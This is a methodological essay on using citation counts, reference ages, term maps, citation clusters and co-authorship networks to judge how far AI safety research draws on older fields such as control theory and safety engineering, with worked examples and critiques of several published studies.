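The citation share of an older field is the number of references to it divided by the total number of references. For more than one paper, it can be computed by pooling the reference lists or by averaging the papers' shares. Pooling the two papers' lists gives 15 of 606 references, or 2.5%, while averaging their shares gives 3.5%. The pooled figure is lower because the longer list has the smaller share and counts for more. In a real corpus, a few long surveys can dominate the pooled figure. Averaging gives every paper equal weight, so a note with ten references counts as much as a survey with 500.

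Neither figure shows whether a share such as 1.1% is low. Judging that requires a baseline, which is the share expected from similar papers. The ratio of observed to expected share is 1 if the corpus cites the field at the baseline rate. If, for example, machine learning papers from 2025 gave 0.5% of their references to the five older fields, the expected number in a list of 436 references would be 2.2. The observed number is 5, so the ratio would be 2.3. If they gave 2%, the expected number would be 8.7 and the ratio 0.6. The same list could therefore show strong or weak interest in the older fields, depending on the baseline. No published figure for this baseline seems to exist.

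Machine learning as a whole is a better baseline for AI safety than the average of all sciences, because most AI safety papers face the same reviewers and page limits as other machine learning papers. The baseline should also match the papers' publication year, since citing habits may have changed between, for example, 2016 and 2025.

Small counts make the ratio unstable. If the expected number is 1 and the paper has 3, the ratio is 3, but chance alone would produce 3 or more about 8% of the time if references were independent. In practice, references are not independent. Amodei and colleagues cite two control theory papers on reachability (the study of which states a system can get into) in the same sentence as two of the borderline works, so one decision produced up to four references. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole papers, not single references.

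The best model for such a study is *We are Who We Cite*, which covers about 77,000 papers on natural language processing and their 3.1 million references. A classifier with 86% accuracy assigned the cited works to 23 broad fields, and a work in two fields counted once for each. Computer science received 81.8% of the references, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%.

Language-processing papers cite psychology less than the average field does, even though only linguistics and mathematics rank higher among the fields they cite outside computer science. The study compares language processing with the average across all 23 fields, and its share of citations is 5.0 percentage points below average for psychology and 6.3 points above for linguistics. The averages work out at about 7.6% for psychology and 1.3% for linguistics, so language-processing papers cite psychology at a third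 of the average rate and linguistics at nearly six times the average. The ratio is more informative for fields as rarely cited as the five older ones, because a difference in percentage points would almost always look negligible.

The study's baseline average for psychology includes psychology's references to itself, a weakness that AI safety researchers should avoid copying. If half of psychologists' references were to psychology, they would add about 2.2 points to the average over 23 fields, and excluding them would close some of the 5-point gap.

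Another of its results, which suggests that language processing has become more insular, also needs a baseline. The share of references from language-processing papers to other language-processing papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020, but reached the average for all fields only in 2022. Language processing was a small field in 1980, with little of its own work to cite, and AI safety was in a similar position a decade ago. The share of AI safety papers' references that go to other AI safety papers would therefore be expected to rise even if interest in the older fields had not changed.

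The study also summarizes the spread of references with an index, calculated as 1 minus the sum of each field's squared share. If eight of ten references go to computer science and one each to mathematics and linguistics, the index is 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. The index is poorly suited to measuring citations to older fields, because replacing the mathematics reference with one to safety engineering leaves it unchanged. It can also be hard to interpret. The study reports an overall value of 0.57 for references from language processing, but if 81.8% of all references go to computer science, the index for the pooled references cannot exceed 0.33. The reported value is presumably an average over something else, perhaps years.

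### The age of references

The age of a reference is the citing paper's year minus the cited work's year. Studies often report the median, the middle value when the ages are in order, because a few very old works can distort the mean. The five references to older fields in the 2025 list have ages of 4, 5, 6, 9 and 71 years. The median is 6, but the 71-year-old Milnor reference raises the mean to 19.

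Reprint dates can skew even the median age of references. The 2016 list dates Başar and Bernhard's book to 2008, but its first edition came out in 1991. Using the original date raises the median age of the five control theory references from 11 years to 17. The 2025 list dates Leveson's 2011 book to 2016 and Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory to 2013.

In both lists, the median age of all the references counted is about two years. That seems very young for a field with several possible ancestors. Researchers on language processing have also worried that their own field cites too little older work. Singh and colleagues' *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) uses the term "citational amnesia" for a tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. It acknowledges that nobody can measure this directly, because "enough", "relevant" and "good" require expert judgement, so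 it measures the age of citations instead.

Bollmann and Elliott found that language-processing papers from 2017 to 2019 cited newer work than papers from earlier in the decade. Nguyen and Eger replied in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024) that a trend in one field means little without other fields for comparison. They compared about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields, submitted between 2013 and 2022, and argued that much of the effect was not specific to language processing.

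*Citation Amnesia* (2024) extended the comparison to 20 fields and the years 1980 to 2023. It found that citation age declined most in language processing and machine learning. This partly supports both sides, since language processing is an extreme case, but so is the neighbouring field of machine learning.

Growth in the number of papers could explain why citations to older work have declined. If a literature doubles every year, about half of its papers are less than a year old, so even an author who picked references at random would cite mostly recent ones. At 5% growth a year, the median age of those references would be about 14 years. However, *Citation Amnesia* reports that the increase in publications did not directly drive the decline, so citation habits probably play some part too.

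These studies are now more useful for their methods than for their figures, because their comparisons end in 2022 or 2023 and AI safety has grown a great deal since. They suggest that machine learning papers on almost any topic cite mostly recent work, so a low median reference age in AI safety is weak evidence that its researchers in particular neglect older work.

A cited work's age is also a poor guide to its field. C. Liu and colleagues' 2021 survey is a recent work in an old field. The oldest of the 436 entries in the 2025 list, Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), belongs to none of the five fields. A study of how AI safety draws on control theory should record each cited work's field and age separately.

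### References between AI safety and AI ethics

The closest measurement for AI safety is of its links with AI ethics, which is not one of the five older fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. They took the safety papers from an existing peer-reviewed collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including their preprints.

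Besides mapping the vocabulary of titles and abstracts, they used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to classify the full text of all but 19 of the papers. The model labeled each paper yes or no for whether it referred to the other field at all, so the result is not a count of entries in its reference list. It also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly the paper engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. A paper that only names or cites the other field in passing gets 2 for engagement. Papers that score below 3 on both scales count as disengaged.

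| | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Never refer to the other field | 75% | 60% |
| Refer to it but remain disengaged | 21% | 34% |
| The rest | About 4% | About 5% |

AI safety papers refer to AI ethics more often than AI ethics papers refer to AI safety, but in both fields, well over 80% of the papers that refer to the other field do not engage with it. Among all the papers that refer to the other field, 5.5% of those in AI ethics reject its framing outright, compared with 0.9% of those in AI safety.

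The 40% figure is the share of AI safety papers that refer to AI ethics, not the share of their citations that go to it. Suppose 100 papers have 50 references each, and 40 of the papers each cite one work of AI ethics. Then 40% of the papers refer to AI ethics, but only 0.8% of the references are to AI ethics works. A study of the older fields could report both figures, since the first shows how widely a field is known and the second shows how much of the cited literature comes from it.

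The scores are somewhat unreliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and agreement was initially a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations for disputed scores and changed some of their own, so the final figures are not fully independent of the model. The check they describe covers the scores but not the yes-or-no answers about references. Still, errors of this size would probably not overturn the finding that most references are superficial, because that majority is so large.

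The 2016 list has a similar weakness. Five of its ten references to older fields appear in a section on related efforts: the three on formal methods, one by Soares and Fallenstein, and one by Weld and Etzioni. In that section, Amodei and colleagues praise the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system but note that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

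## Reading maps built from shared terms and shared references

Anyone counting citations to control theory first has to decide which cited works are control theory. With a map, the researcher can make that decision later, after software has grouped papers or words by how closely they are linked. This is convenient for a field with unclear borders, but the names of the groups and any account of where they came from are supplied by the researcher who looks at them.

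### How each map is made

A term map is built from the words in papers' titles and abstracts, not from their reference lists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a standard procedure: they remove common words such as "the", reduce the others to a base form, and count each term once per paper. A program called VOSviewer links two terms if they occur in the same paper, and the link is stronger the more papers contain both. The program leaves out rare terms and those it scores as less relevant, then sorts the rest into clusters of terms that tend to occur together.

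A direct-citation map shows papers, with a link between two papers if one cites the other. An algorithm divides the papers into clusters, with many citations within clusters and fewer between them. Each paper usually goes into only one cluster, so a paper that draws equally on AI and control engineering is grouped with one field or the other.

A bibliographic coupling map also consists of papers, but it links two papers if they cite the same works, whether or not they cite each other. Some studies give popular references less weight. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) uses fractional counting, which divides the weight of a shared reference by the number of times the corpus cites it. A book cited by only two papers adds 1/2 to the link between them, while a book cited by 200 papers adds 1/200 to the link between any two of those papers.

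### Four papers, three maps

Four invented papers show how far the maps can disagree.

| Paper | Main terms in the abstract | References |
|---|---|---|
| A (AI safety, 2024): keeping a learning robot within limits | constraint, agent, stability | Paper C; two control textbooks |
| B (control engineering, 2019): keeping drones within limits | constraint, agent, stability | Two statistics books |
| C (AI safety, 2021): learning from human ratings | human, feedback, preference | The same two statistics books |
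| D (control engineering, 2023): adapting a car to its driver | human, feedback, preference | Paper B; the same two control textbooks |

The term map has two clusters of words, one from A and B and the other from C and D, which would suggest that each AI safety paper has a counterpart in control engineering. The direct-citation map pairs A with C and B with D, so AI safety and control engineering look like separate communities. The coupling map pairs A with D, because both cite the control textbooks, and B with C, because both cite the statistics books.

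A is the only AI safety paper here that cites control theory, and only the coupling map gives any sign of this. But A took nothing from D. They are linked because they cite the same textbooks. This link is no stronger than the statistics link between B and C, so a reader has to look up the shared references to tell the two apart.

The direct-citation map didn't show A's use of control theory because the textbooks A cites weren't among the four papers mapped. A study that maps only AI safety papers has the same problem on a larger scale, because it leaves out nearly everything in the older field.

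Popular references make the groups in a coupling map harder to tell apart unless the study adjusts for them. If all four papers also cited one famous book on deep learning, a simple count would give A and D three shared references and A and B one. With fractional counting, A and D would have a link of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.25 and A and B a link of 0.25, so the link between A and D would be five times as strong as the link between A and B, instead of three times.

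### The term map in *AI Safety for Everyone*

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* contains the best-known argument that uses a map to trace AI safety's ancestry. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for records that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search, which ended on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. Snowballing, which here meant looking for work related to 11 influential papers, added 117. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383.

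Their term map had four clusters, and they compared each with an older kind of safety work.

| Cluster | Typical concerns | Older practice they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations | Trust, accountability, effects on people and society | Protecting the public in aviation and medicine |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Optimality, stability, constraints | Control theory and systems engineering |
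| Supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) | Noise, outliers, accuracy | Reliability engineering |
| Adversarial attacks | Attacks on deep neural networks, and defences | Cybersecurity |

They write that the safe reinforcement learning cluster "directly mirrors" the principles of control theory and systems engineering. They call AI safety a natural extension of older safety practice on the basis of all four comparisons.

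Their case is stronger than the map alone suggests. They read all 383 papers and labelled the risks and methods in each, and those labels also showed a resemblance to engineering. About a tenth of the papers presented algorithms with mathematical proofs, typically in the style of verification, and some of these used Lyapunov functions, a standard tool in control theory for proving that a system is stable. "Natural extension" can also mean simply that AI safety works on similar problems for similar reasons, which doesn't depend on what anyone had read. In Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh explains that the review was meant to test how well the research fits the idea that AI safety is about preventing extinction by powerful AI. The many papers on noisy data, constraints and attacks are good evidence for that purpose, and counting references would add little.

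But *AI Safety for Everyone* also refers to the field's "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices" and describes AI safety as an "organic evolution" of earlier safety research. The map is much weaker evidence for these historical claims.

Part of the resemblance comes from the search. Every paper from the databases had to contain some form of "safe", "robust" or "align", so the resulting vocabulary naturally sounds like safety work. The clearest example is the supervised learning cluster, which covers methods such as support vector machines and random forests and how well they cope with noise and outliers. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate outliers, so this cluster looks at least as much like statistics as like reliability engineering.

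The safe reinforcement learning cluster is harder to explain as a product of the search terms, because they didn't include "stability" or "constraint". But those words are common throughout reinforcement learning, including in work with no safety aim. The review doesn't include a comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning papers, so it can't show whether safety researchers draw on control theory more than others in the field. If the two groups used control vocabulary equally often, the words might still have come from control theory, but reinforcement learning as a whole would have borrowed them, not safety research in particular.

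The map's settings also favour general words, because a term had to occur in at least ten of the 383 papers (2.6%) to be included. Words such as "system" easily meet that threshold, but a specialised term from control theory might not, even though it would be a better clue to the research's origins.

The selection rules may also have hidden some real ties. The review left out papers specific to one area of application, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give safe AI for electrical grids as an example in their later study. Control and safety engineers presumably write many papers of that kind, so the map could understate how much the older fields contribute.

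A shared word can mean different things in two fields. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded to include matters such as mental wellbeing. An abstract about a chatbot's effect on lonely users and one about a pressure valve could both contain "safety", "risk" and "failure". Writing style can also make abstracts from different fields look alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the abstracts of AI safety and AI ethics papers have become more similar over time, but they caution that AI writing tools may recently have made scientific prose more uniform.

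The limitations stated in *AI Safety for Everyone* mostly concern coverage. The search captured the field at one moment and left out forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. It also concentrated on peer-reviewed work, so it missed much that appears only as preprints, and snowballing only partly filled that gap. The two researchers added their own keywords to each paper, which introduced some bias, though they think it had minimal effect on the conclusions. They ask readers to interpret the findings with caution. None of these caveats addresses the inference from similar vocabulary to historical roots.

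Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rely less on such maps in their later work. For the 2026 study, they drew new term maps but put them in an appendix. They used the maps to help design their categories but otherwise didn't discuss them, because the maps were too high-level for detailed analysis. The study compared particular risks in AI safety and AI ethics rather than tracing the origins of either field, but maps too coarse for that comparison are unlikely to settle where one of the fields came from.

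Azmi and colleagues offer an even coarser picture, based on the subject areas of the journals and conference series that published 608 papers. Each paper can have several subject labels. Computer science accounts for 40.3% of all labels, engineering 14.4%, mathematics 12.5%, and the social sciences and the arts and humanities 6.8% each. Of the 608 papers, 455 (75%) have the computer science label and 163 (27%) the engineering label. An engineering label shows where a paper appeared but not what it cites.

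"Safety Engineering" is one of the most frequent keywords in the same study, with 52 occurrences. Azmi and colleagues list it as an author keyword, but their list also contains "Article", "Human" and "Reinforcement Learnings", which look like terms added by a database. An indexer may therefore have assigned the phrase to some of these papers, whose authors may never have used it.

### Citation clusters around three safety topics

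CSET's Map of Science could in principle do better, because it uses actual citations and covers research far beyond AI. Toner and Acharya's eight clusters fall into three topics: robustness (three clusters, 6,154 papers), interpretability (two clusters, 5,004 papers) and reward learning (three clusters, 4,039 papers). In reward learning, a system infers what it should aim for, often from human behaviour or feedback.

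The map arranges clusters by the strength of the citation links between them, so it should show whether, for example, the robustness clusters are close to control engineering. But CSET's study doesn't give the positions of the eight clusters or the strength of their links to clusters outside machine learning. Its only evidence about ties to other fields comes from the contents of the clusters.

Reward learning has the clearest tie to older work. All three of its clusters belonged to human-robot interaction research, and much of the work seemed to have aims other than AI safety, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. The most cited paper in these clusters was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, followed by papers from 2004 and 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour. The papers that CSET singled out as most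 cited in robustness and interpretability date from 2014 and 2015. This is decent evidence that reward learning was an established line of work in robotics before it became a safety topic. But robotics isn't one of the five older fields, and the study doesn't trace what roboticists took from control theory.

The robustness clusters look more self-contained. The largest, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The cluster on testing and verifying machine learning systems also contains some work on adversarial examples. The verification papers in this cluster must have citation links to the rest of it, but they could also cite the formal methods literature heavily, and the published figures wouldn't show it.

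CSET's rule that at least half the papers in a cluster must be about AI made ties to other fields harder to find. Suppose a cluster had 1,000 papers, 400 on AI and 600 on control engineering, and 200 of the papers contained the phrase "safe exploration". It would easily pass the keyword test but fail the AI content test. The rule could therefore exclude a cluster where AI safety researchers and control engineers cited one another freely. It also excluded the cluster containing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" from the eight.

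Judging relevance was also difficult. From a shortlist of 13 clusters, Toner and Acharya discarded those in which fewer than 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant. Their estimate of the share of relevant papers in one reward learning cluster is 81% in the main text but 56% in the appendix. Both figures are above the 40% cutoff, but they differ by 25 points, far more than the stated margin of 10 points.

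The clusters change as new papers bring new citations, and a major update in August 2021 replaced all eight before the study came out. CSET lists the closest match for each in the new map. Anyone using such a map to argue about a field's origins should check that a supposed neighbour is still there after an update.

### Shared references in research on catastrophic risk

Jehn and colleagues applied bibliographic coupling to a literature that overlaps with AI safety. They took 3,437 documents from OpenAlex that mention "global catastrophic risk" (roughly, a threat of mass death) or "existential risk" (roughly, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). They then cut the set to 1,105 by removing documents with few or no references in common with the main group, very small clusters, and off-topic clusters, such as those where "existential risk" referred to an illness.

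There were ten main clusters, including climate change, governance, pandemics, food security, risk management and artificial intelligence. AI had the most papers, with climate change close behind. AI also comes up in several other clusters. It appears as both a help and a danger in the writing on pandemics, and mostly as one technological risk among others in the clusters on risk management and on reasoning about risk.

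The AI cluster shares many of its references with a cluster called Foundations, which contains general works such as Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper defining existential risk. The only comparable overlap is between Foundations and climate change. Jehn and colleagues think the AI overlap is large because many early scholars of existential risk were particularly interested in advanced AI. The overlap supports a claim of continuity between writing on AI risk and the study of human extinction, but not a claim of continuity with engineering.

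That result, too, partly reflects the search. Every document in this corpus had to mention existential or global catastrophic risk, and the AI papers were closely tied to the founding works on existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone*, which required a form of "safe", "robust" or "align" in every paper it drew from databases, concluded that AI safety extends older safety engineering. In both cases, the search terms made it easier to find links to the older literature they suggested.

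The map shows little about the five older fields because the corpus includes their papers only if they use one of the two phrases. The AI cluster includes a survey by Andrew Critch and David Krueger that discusses formal verification as a possible safeguard, and work on whether machines can be moral agents, which is close to machine ethics. But an ordinary paper on model checking would never mention existential risk, so the map has no formal methods cluster that could appear near the AI papers.

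Research on nuclear war has no cluster of its own on the map, though it is decades older than the term "global catastrophic risk" and plainly relevant to it. Someone who knew only the map might think hardly anyone had studied the dangers of nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues suggest that the cluster is missing because this research was already a separate field with its own concerns when the newer terms appeared.

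Missing data can also make literatures look separate. About half the documents had no connection to the main group. In most cases their references overlapped very little with the others, but some had incorrect or missing reference lists in OpenAlex. A paper with no recorded reference list will appear unconnected no matter what it cites. One of the unconnected works, by Coze, treats existential risk as a consequence of large technical systems, a subject close to safety engineering, so the map leaves out at least one possible link to an older field. The corpus also lacks most of the technical work on the Alignment Forum.

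### How far a map supports continuity

A term map shows which topics are similar but not whether work on one drew on work on the other, so its main use here is to suggest where to look for borrowing. The safe reinforcement learning cluster, for example, is worth following up in the control theory literature.

A direct-citation map can show more, because a citation has a direction and a date. If many papers in a robustness cluster cited older work in a control engineering cluster, the map would show a route from one field to the other, though some of the citations might be mere courtesies. CSET's published results support continuity between reward learning and robotics, but they don't settle the question for the five older fields.

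Bibliographic coupling can show that AI safety papers and control papers draw on the same sources, but it works best for papers of similar age. A 2025 paper and a 1985 paper can share only references published by 1985. In the two AI safety reference lists counted earlier, the median reference was about two years old, so such a pair would probably share no references, even if the newer paper took its whole method from the older one. Jehn and colleagues chose coupling because researchers generally regard it as the best bibliometric measure of a field's current state, but that does not make it a good measure of the field's ancestry. Their result is good evidence that writing on AI risk is tied to the founding works on existential risk, although their corpus was likely to contain such a tie.

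A better test for control theory would take fairly little work, because Scopus records include reference lists and VOSviewer, the program that drew the term maps, also does bibliographic coupling. Someone could compare the average links between 300 papers on safe reinforcement learning, 300 on ordinary reinforcement learning and 300 on control engineering, all from the same years. If safe reinforcement learning had a link of 0.06 to control engineering and ordinary reinforcement learning had 0.02, safety researchers would share three times as much with control engineers as ordinary reinforcement learning researchers do. The next step would be to list the shared references. A few textbooks on optimisation would mean little, but a long list of works on stability and reachability would justify reading the papers to see how they use those works.

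## Reading co-authorship networks

A co-authorship network records only who has written papers with whom and contains no references. Two teams have drawn such networks for AI safety, but their results provide much less evidence about the older fields than a phrase like "83% homophily" might suggest.

### Links, weights and bridges

Each point in the network is a researcher, and a link joins two researchers who have written a paper together. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla, who work on AI safety, write one paper, and Dev, Ewa and Finn, who work on AI ethics, write another. Carla and Dev then write a third. Six of the network's seven links join people in the same field, so its homophily is 6/7, or 86%.

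Carla and Dev are bridging authors because they connect the two groups. The usual measure of this role is betweenness, the number of shortest paths between other people that pass through a given person. Every path from Ana or Ben to the three ethics researchers goes through Carla, so her betweenness is 6. Dev's is also 6, and everyone else's is 0.

An unweighted link is the same whether two people wrote a paper alone together or were two of fifty authors. Newman, in *Who is the best connected scientist?*, accounts for this by having each paper with n authors add 1/(n − 1) to the link between any two of them. Two people who share three papers, with four, two and three authors, have a link weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6. In the example, the six links within groups weigh 1/2 each and the link between Carla and Dev weighs 1, so homophily falls from 86% to 75%. Weights of 1/√(n − 1), which fall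 more slowly as n grows, would give 81%. Homophily figures from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both weight links the same way.

### The split between safety and AI ethics

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They kept the 11,831 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to cut these to 6,442. They labelled a paper "pure" safety if it matched only safety keywords, "pure" ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, using the combined scores of their papers. The author network includes only people with at least two papers in the corpus, which left 4,564 of 20,690 authors: 1,233 pure safety, 1,003 pure ethics and 2,328 mixed.

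Overall homophily among authors was 83.1%, but it was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for links involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure can be higher than both because it isn't an average of them. A link between the groups counts once in the overall figure, but it is included in both groups' figures. In the small example, each group has four links, three of them internal, so each group's homophily is 75%, while overall homophily is 86%. The three published percentages imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the groups.

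The breakdown of those 100 links has no category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller write that the 83.1% covers authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but this can't be right under their own definition. No links would cross between the groups, because a paper shared by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. They must have sorted the mixed authors into the two groups, presumably by which kind of keyword was more common in their papers. The 83.1% then describes people who lean towards safety or ethics, many of whom have worked on both.

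The natural baseline for the 83.1% is random mixing. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors chose partners at random among themselves, about (1,233² + 1,003²)/2,236², or 50%, of links would be within a group. The mixed authors could change those group sizes, but the 100 links above give nearly the same baseline. About 55% of the link ends belong to safety researchers and 45% to ethics researchers, and 0.55² + 0.45² is also about 0.5. The finding is therefore an excess of roughly 33 percentage points over random mixing.

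Roytburg and Miller tested the result against two null models, which are randomised versions of the data. One kept the network and shuffled the labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of links but randomly changed whom those links led to. The observed homophily was significantly higher than in either. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) used a similar test on co-authorship in computer science and did not find the gender homophily that some earlier studies of scientists had reported. One explanation it offers is that measuring homophily correctly requires controlling for network structure.

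Neither null model accounts for a circularity in the labels, however. An author's label comes from the same papers that create the author's links, so co-authors automatically tend to share a label. Suppose every author has written three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and authors take the label of the majority. Two authors who share one paper will have the same label 62.5% of the time, even though nobody prefers their own group. If they share all three, they will always have the same label. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels, recalculate the authors' labels and measure homophily again. This seems feasible, since Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data. The split would probably remain, but the excess might be much smaller than 33 points.

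Their other well-known finding, as worded in the abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. However, the results are about authors, ranked by their number of links. The table gives the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers that pass through the top authors.

| | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
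| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the paths. Nearly all of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific authors lie on most paths between any two people, whatever their field. Newman found the same tendency among physicists: on average, 64% of a physicist's shortest paths to other scientists ran through a single collaborator. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile and say it decays much faster than in the null models as they remove the best-connected authors. But when they remove 200 authors, the share for the top 5% drops by 37 percentage points, compared with 39 in the shuffled version and 59 in the rewired one.

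The distances between researchers suggest a milder split. Among safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% are within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are that close, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

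### A network of 200 papers

The smaller project, by social science PhD students at Columbia University, covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. To represent what practitioners regard as the canon, the students started with landmark papers, added others by following social media, forums and prominent researchers, and checked the result against four reading lists. They weighted links by 1/√(n − 1) and called this Newman's weighting, although Newman's formula has no square root.

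More than 95% of the authors belonged to the main component, the largest set of people connected by some chain of co-authors. The students took this as a sign of a densely connected community. But Newman had earlier found main components of about 93% in biomedicine and 85% in physics, which makes the result less striking. Long author lists also raise the percentage, since the 200 papers average at least nine authors each and a single paper can connect many people at once.

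Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness. Most of them had moved between sectors mid-career. In the network of institutions, universities were the most central, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers but collaborated less widely.

The students also reported an assortativity of 0.087 for the institutions. Assortative mixing is the tendency of points in a network to link to others like themselves, as Newman describes it in *Mixing patterns in networks*, so for social groups it is another name for homophily. The coefficient has the chance level built in:

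assortativity = (observed share within groups − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The coefficient is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete separation. If chance would put half the links within groups, 0.087 means that about 54% of links are within groups. On the same scale, the 83.1% for safety and ethics is about 0.66. The two results are compatible because the students' coefficient appears to compare types of institution, such as universities and companies, which could collaborate freely on AI safety while both avoided AI ethics.

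Commenters objected that 200 papers was a small and selective base. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including several similar programmes would bring in 400 to 500, many of them missing from the corpus. Such programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which could partly explain why universities looked so central. Another commenter wrote that building a corpus from what a few communities treat as canon shapes the conclusions. The students agreed that a larger corpus would be an important check. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the results in a fragmented field, but a canon, like the 2020 database's motive test, would tend to leave out verification papers known mainly to verification researchers.

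### Collaborators, strangers and the dead

Both teams chose co-authorship for sensible reasons. Roytburg and Miller argue that writing a paper together shows full engagement with a colleague's research. The students struggled to find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints. They also thought a citation was much more ambiguous than a shared byline.

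Co-authorship carries some information about citation. *Evolution of interdependent co-authorship and citation networks* (2019) finds that citations between two researchers rise sharply when they write a paper together and then decline. In *A small world of citations?*, Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011) sorted the references of papers in eight specialties by how close the citing and cited authors were in the co-authorship network. From 1986 to 1995, authors cited their recent co-authors 20 to 155 times as often as expected by chance, depending on the specialty. This is partly because people who write together usually work on the same topics.

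But a high rate per person can still produce a small share of all references. In economics, history and sociology, Wallace and colleagues found practically no references to recent co-authors or to those people's own co-authors. Self-citations made up 10% to 20% of references (the abstract and the main text disagree about which figure applies to the social sciences), so at least four in five references went to people with no recent link to the citing authors. The analysis left out works more than ten years older than the citing paper, which would exclude most of the older fields' founding literature.

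A co-authorship network can miss the influence of older literatures because researchers can use the work of people they have never written with. Leonard Savage died in 1971, so nobody writing about AI agents today can write a paper with him. An engineer can also take a method from Leveson's book without meeting her. A paper with a single author creates no link, so a philosopher who always writes alone is missing from the network no matter how many people read the work. This omission probably affects decision theory and machine ethics more than the engineering fields.

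"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has five references to control theory, one of which is to a 2012 article by Jacob Steinhardt, also an author of "Concrete Problems", and the roboticist Russ Tedrake. A co-authorship network would connect the paper's authors to robotics through Steinhardt if it went back to 2012, but not if it began in 2015 or 2020. Whatever its start date, the network would not show the paper's use of Başar and Bernhard's book on control unless one of the paper's authors had also written with Başar or Bernhard.

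Roytburg and Miller describe their findings as a measure of social and institutional separation, and say that citation networks would capture the more passive kinds of influence.

### Labelling authors by their earlier venues

Neither network labels authors as control theorists, safety engineers, verification researchers, decision theorists or machine ethicists. The students distinguished authors by institution and sector. Roytburg and Miller used two keyword lists, with "formal verification" and "fail-safe" on the safety list and "machine ethics" on the ethics list. A co-authorship link between a verification researcher and an alignment researcher will usually count as evidence that AI safety is insular, while one between a machine ethicist and an alignment researcher may count as a bridge to AI ethics. The two-paper minimum also excludes a control engineer who joined a safety team for only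 one paper.

Analysts could label authors by where they published before their first AI safety paper. For example, articles in *Automatica* would indicate a background in control theory, and papers at the conference Computer Aided Verification would indicate one in formal methods. Without the cut-off date, a safety researcher who later published at a control conference could be mislabeled as a former control theorist. A reasonable rule might require two earlier papers in a field, or a third of the author's earlier output.

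Homophily, measured as the share of co-authorship links that fall within a group, would be misleading for groups this small. Suppose 100 of 4,000 AI safety authors have a background in control theory. If everyone chose co-authors at random, about 95% of links would still fall within a group, because most authors are in the larger one. A better measure would compare the number of links between the groups with the number expected by chance. Here, about 4.9% of links would connect the two groups by chance, so 9.8% would be twice the expected rate. The same calculation for ordinary machine learning authors would show whether AI safety is unusual.

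The labels would contain several kinds of error:

- **Shared names.** Two American mathematicians in different fields are both called Norman Lloyd Johnson, and a program working from names can't tell them apart. In one biomedical database, Newman counted 1.52 million authors when he used all initials and 1.09 million when he used only the first.
- **Missing histories.** A doctoral student who trained in control engineering but published nothing before moving to AI safety would have no label.
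- **Scattered venues.** Decision theorists publish in philosophy, economics and statistics journals, and machine ethics has few venues of its own. A list good enough for control theory could miss most people in these two fields.
- **Several interests.** Newman published in both statistical physics and palaeontology. An early paper in a control journal may be a minor part of someone's career, or the work of a co-author who supplied all the control theory.

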